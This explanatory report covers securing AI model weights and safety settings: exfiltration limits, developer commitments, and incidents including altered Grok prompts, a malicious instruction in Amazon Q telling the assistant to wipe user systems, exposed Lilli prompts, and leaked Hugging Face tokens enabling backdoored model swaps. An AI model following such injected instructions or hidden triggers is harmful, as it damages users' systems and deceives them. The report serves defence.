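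A strict limit also restricts legitimate use. Five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, one protected system could serve only eight people at a time. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work.

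An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that a server's answers are ones the model would produce. The check is meant to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

### What developers commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping or improving its "ASL-3" protections regardless of what its competitors do. It calls for security roughly in line with SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it applies to models that could greatly help skilled teams make new chemical or biological weapons or that could automate AI research.

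Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people and control over which programs staff computers may run. The company's earlier plans, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, included decoy weights and temporary access to the real ones, which required a physical security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

Anthropic's ASL-3 covers fewer kinds of attackers than RAND's similarly named SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, while RAND's SL3 includes insiders. The exclusion also matters for stolen credentials, because a thief with an employee's login looks like an insider.

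Earlier versions of the policy went further in one respect, by committing Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't meet the required standards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now plans ambitious security research projects for its most advanced future models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that it had begun two of them by April 2026.

Google DeepMind also refers to RAND's levels, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company's promise of security "generally aligned with" a RAND level as vague. Google DeepMind says this means following RAND's goals and principles, not its detailed benchmarks, so it could claim a level without adopting all of RAND's measures. Like Anthropic, it recommends level 4 for models that automate AI research but says the whole field has to adopt that level.

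The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers have made no public commitment on security, while others commit to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that no one publicly states which level the developers have reached. The speaker guesses that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may have begun SL4. If that is right, most developers have some protection against a criminal with a leaked key but not enough against a leading state.

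### Two incidents in October 2026

Two security incidents at leading developers became public in October 2026, and neither showed any sign that someone had reached the weights.

AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral entered through third-party software and reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the exposed data included meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic says that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also says that no one accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

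This fits a design that keeps the weights away from ordinary business systems, but it doesn't fully test that design. Cathedral's researchers wanted to demonstrate a weakness, whereas a thief might have spent weeks looking for a way further in. A thief could start by searching Slack, since staff at many companies paste passwords into it.

OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a San Francisco office around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the device was meant to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

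A recording device can't copy a terabyte of weights, but it could capture a description of the architecture or the training methods. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because many staff need to know it and an engineer can memorise it.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one permanent leak of a model that was then among the best, and possibly a second, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both can be true if a leak by someone who already had permission to hold the weights doesn't count as theft.

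The owner of stolen weights may never find out about the theft. The original file stays where it was, and the thief runs the copy elsewhere, so the owner sees no strange requests in the logs and no extra charges on the bill. Even misuse that appears in logs can go unnoticed for weeks, as in the METR and Mythos cases.

A state that steals weights also has good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovers a theft may want to keep it from customers and investors. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that rules for advanced AI define unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident". If the law required developers to report every such incident, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no weights had been stolen.

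How strongly the lack of known cases counts as evidence against theft depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a certain model, and that such a theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public. If they hear of no theft, they should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If a theft would have an 80% chance of becoming public, they should lower it to about 5%. An 80% chance is more plausible for theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish the weights. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states.

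### What the strictest levels cost

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, especially about measures that slow down work. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access was in the low tens. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

The security requirements start to hinder work at SL3. Much existing software for finding errors or studying a model's inner workings reads the full weights, which SL3 forbids except on an isolated network. This slows research, including some meant to make models safer. At SL4, popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required security review because it relies on so much outside code. At SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a product.

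Google DeepMind argues that for some dangerous capabilities, higher security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation, because society could adapt to a theft and automated defences could limit the damage. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its security while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

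Anthropic's argument is a reason for one company not to pause alone, but it doesn't show that current security is enough. A developer also has reason to spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. RAND suggests that restricting how researchers use the weights could reduce the conflict between security and research, for example by letting them run experiments without being able to copy the weights.

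The value of strict protection also depends on what a thief could get for free. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that anyone can already download most leading Chinese models. A stolen model gives a thief an advantage only while it is better than these, so SL5 is easier to justify for a model that is far ahead. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is part of an effort to turn SL5 into rules developers can adopt.

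Developers can make a leaked credential much less dangerous without reaching SL5. Physical security keys, temporary access and two-person approval are SL2 and SL3 measures, and they slow research far less than moving the weights to an isolated network.

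## Who can change a model's safety settings?

Safety settings are the instructions, filters, thresholds, logging and permissions that determine how a deployed model is restrained. Changing them doesn't require access to the model's weights, and a single credential with the right permission may be enough. Unlike stealing a copy of the weights, changing the settings alters the system the owner is running, which may then give harmful answers to every user. The owner can restore the old settings, but users will already have received the answers the model gave in the meantime.

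There is much less public evidence about unauthorised changes to safety settings than about leaked keys. Researchers can search GitHub for keys and test them, but outsiders can't count these changes inside a company. The public evidence is mainly a few incidents that companies chose to describe and demonstrations by firms that sell security products.

### Which credential changes which setting

Amazon's Bedrock has a separate permission for many safety settings. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), the security company XM Cyber explains what an attacker could do with each. Permission to update guardrails, Amazon's name for its filters, is enough to lower their thresholds or unblock forbidden topics. Another permission covers the prompt templates that a company's applications share. Changing a template doesn't require a new release, so monitoring only releases would miss the change. XM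 Cyber says it validated these attacks, but it reports none against a real customer.

| Setting | Credential that can change it | How a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) | On Bedrock, one that can update prompts or agents. Elsewhere, any that can edit the file or database holding the prompt | The text differs from the approved version |
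| Filters and thresholds | On Bedrock, one that can update or delete guardrails | An entry in the audit log, or fewer blocked requests |
| Logging | One that can change where logs go or delete them | A new destination, or a gap in the records |
| Per-customer exemptions | An administrator's account at the developer | An exempt customer with no matching approval |
| Fine-tuning rights (permission to train the model further) | An administrator's account that grants permissions | A new permission, training job or custom model |
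| Model version served | A login that can deploy the application, or a token that can replace the model's files | The version or file fingerprint differs from the approved one |

Developers publish little about how they control exemptions and fine-tuning rights internally, so those two rows describe typical arrangements.

Changes to logging can hide other changes. LLMjacking thieves already check whether an account records prompts. XM Cyber points out that an attacker with enough permissions could send the logs to their own storage and read every later prompt, or delete the evidence of earlier misuse. Exemptions can also be hard to notice, because a filter may stop keeping records when it is off, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

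### Filters that the caller controls

On some services, anyone who can use a model can also weaken its filters. Google's *Safety settings* explains that a program with an ordinary API key can set a filter threshold in each request to the Gemini API. The default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so someone who steals a key may find the adjustable filters already off. The model can still refuse because of its training, and Google can block a request for other reasons, such as prohibited content. Any threshold the thief sets applies only to the thief's own requests, so it doesn't change what the owner's customers see.

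Amazon lets customers separate the two rights. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025), a customer can require a particular guardrail, and Bedrock then rejects any request that doesn't use it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a broader control that lets a company's management account impose a guardrail on model requests from all the company's other accounts. A department can add its own guardrails, but the company's guardrail still applies.

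With these controls, someone who steals an application's credential can't send requests without the required filter. But a rule that checks only the guardrail's identifier won't detect when someone uses an administrator's stolen credential to weaken that guardrail. The rule also needs to specify a version that nobody can edit.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok received an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said code reviewers had missed the change.

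Users found the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt, and the company then removed the instruction. Babuschkin said this showed the system was working, but the change had already reached the public by the time users found it.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorised and said that it had "circumvented" the company's code review for prompts. xAI promised three measures:

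- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

xAI didn't say who made the change or how they avoided the review. Grok blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence of who edited its prompt. Neither company account mentions a stolen credential. The February change came from an employee, and xAI's promise to restrict employees suggests that the May one did too. A thief with the same employee's login might have been able to make the same change.

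Publishing prompts helps only if the published text matches the prompt in use. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt. Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history. xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, and Willison recommended automatically publishing each new version when the company deploys it.

### Instructions that an outsider could change

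In July 2025, an attacker used a credential to alter Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds an AI coding assistant to Microsoft's code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an overly broad GitHub token in the settings of the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the public repository, and the next release automatically included that code.

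The addition instructed the assistant to wipe the user's system and delete cloud resources, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. The change entered the repository on 13 July and reached users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, six days before anyone discovered it. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS revoked the token and withdrew the release.

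Prompts may also sit in an ordinary database with weaker protection than the application's code. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that in February 2026 an AI agent with no login got into the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant. The agent exploited a flaw that let text in a web request run as a database command. CodeWall says the flaw allowed data to be changed as well as read, and that the database held Lilli's system prompts, including its rules on what to refuse. An attacker could therefore have rewritten those rules without deploying new code.

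CodeWall doesn't report that anyone changed a prompt. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data, but it doesn't discuss the prompts. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact commands it used, so outsiders can't confirm all its claims. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, says that changing a prompt leaves no log trail, but that depends on whether the database records edits.

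### Tokens that can replace a published model

Hugging Face tokens can give write access to models that other people download. In November 2023, Lanyado searched GitHub and Hugging Face for these tokens and checked which ones worked (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). Of 1,681 working tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change organisations' repositories. The organisations included the owners of the language models Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia. Lanyado demonstrated the access by creating a repository named "test" in the account that publishes Llama. Some tokens could also change datasets that other developers use for training.

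A thief with such a token could replace a model in three steps:

1. The thief uploads altered weights to the model's usual repository.
2. A company's program asks for the model by name, without specifying a version, and downloads the new files.
3. The company serves the altered model to its own users.

The thief could train the altered model to behave normally except when a prompt contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests might not reveal the change. The repository's history would show the new files, but the company would have to check it. The company can protect itself by specifying an exact version and verifying the files' fingerprints, though it would then have to review and adopt later fixes itself.

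Many owners, including Meta, revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado reported them. Hugging Face has since added several protections:

- **Scanning:** Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes automatic scans for secrets in repositories, which also test whether the secrets work.
- **Narrower tokens:** Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends tokens limited to particular models for programs in regular use.
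- **Revocation by strangers:** Anyone who finds a leaked token can send it to Hugging Face, which disables it and emails the owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use it to test tokens.
- **Publishing without a stored token:** Since June 2026, a build system can prove its identity and receive a short-lived token, as Hugging Face announced in its changelog.

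According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, organisations still accept broad tokens by default, and only paying organisations can require an administrator to approve tokens. Even then, tokens that administrators create for themselves need no approval, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can create one without review.

Tokens also continue to leak. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that one company's leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models. Short-lived tokens don't remove the risk. PyPI, which offers the same kind of publishing for Python packages, warns in its *Security model* that a weakness in the build process can be as serious as a stolen credential.

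### A change request from proposal to use

Suppose a kitchenware shop has an AI assistant whose filter for dangerous content keeps blocking questions about sharpening knives. Ben, a developer, wants to change the threshold from "block medium and above" to "block only high", two of the options in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. The shop keeps its settings in a file, and a change goes through six steps:

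1. **Proposal.** Ben submits the new file with his reason and some test results. His credential lets him propose a change but not approve it.
2. **Approval.** Priya reviews the request. Her credential lets her approve changes but not make them. Her approval covers a fingerprint of the exact file, so it no longer counts if Ben edits the file afterwards.
3. **Signature.** A separate service checks the approval and signs the file with a private key that neither of them can read. The file includes a version number, which stops an attacker from bringing back an older file with a valid signature.
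4. **Record.** The service writes the old setting, the new setting and both names to a log in another account. Ben and Priya can read the log but can't change or delete entries.
5. **Loading.** The assistant's server checks the signature and version number before it uses the file.
6. **Comparison.** Every five minutes, another program compares the running settings with the latest approved file and raises an alarm if they differ.

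Two-person approval fails if the reviewer overlooks the problem, as xAI's reviewers did in February. It also fails if a thief can use both people's credentials, so each approval should require a physical security key.

Signing protects against edits that bypass review. If Lilli's server had accepted only signed prompts, an attacker who rewrote the database could not have put the new text into use without the signing key. The same check could have blocked the May change to Grok if the person who made it couldn't sign the prompt or alter the check. It might not have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because the malicious code entered the repository before the release and the normal release process could have signed it.

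The comparison catches changes made after the file has loaded, or directly in a cloud provider's settings. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* describes a detection rule that searches Amazon's audit log for such changes. If a change is unauthorised, Elastic recommends restoring the approved guardrail, disabling the access key used to make the change and reviewing what else the key's holder did. It also advises companies to let only a few administrators weaken or delete guardrails.

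### When a check fails

If the server can't confirm the signature, it should refuse to load the new settings. METR's broken login check instead let everyone in. But refusing can cause outages. AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in a company-wide policy makes every Bedrock request across the affected accounts fail, so one typing error could stop all of a company's assistants at once.

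The shop can reduce this risk by trying the change on a test account first. If the new file fails its check, the server can keep using the last approved one. If it can't verify any file, the safest choice is to take the assistant offline. A kitchenware shop can accept an outage more easily than a hospital whose staff rely on an assistant for urgent questions, so the hospital would also need a way to work without the assistant.

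### Emergency access

Some changes can't wait for a second person. Suppose that late on a Saturday, the assistant starts telling customers to mix dangerous cleaning products, and Priya isn't answering her phone. Lena, the engineer on call, needs a way to act alone.

She uses a physical security key to request emergency access, which expires after one hour. The request immediately alerts Ben, Priya and the security team, and the protected log records everything she does. Her access lets her tighten the filters or turn the assistant off, but not loosen the filters or change the logging. Any stricter setting she applies stays in place after her access expires, until two people have reviewed it.

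RAND warned about "break glass" accounts because one such credential may give access to everything. Lena's emergency credential would be less useful to a thief, who could take the assistant offline but couldn't remove its safeguards. However, the same limits could keep Lena from fixing a filter that was blocking urgent, legitimate questions. For that case, the shop could let her restore one earlier version that two people had already approved, and the server would accept that version only until her access expired.
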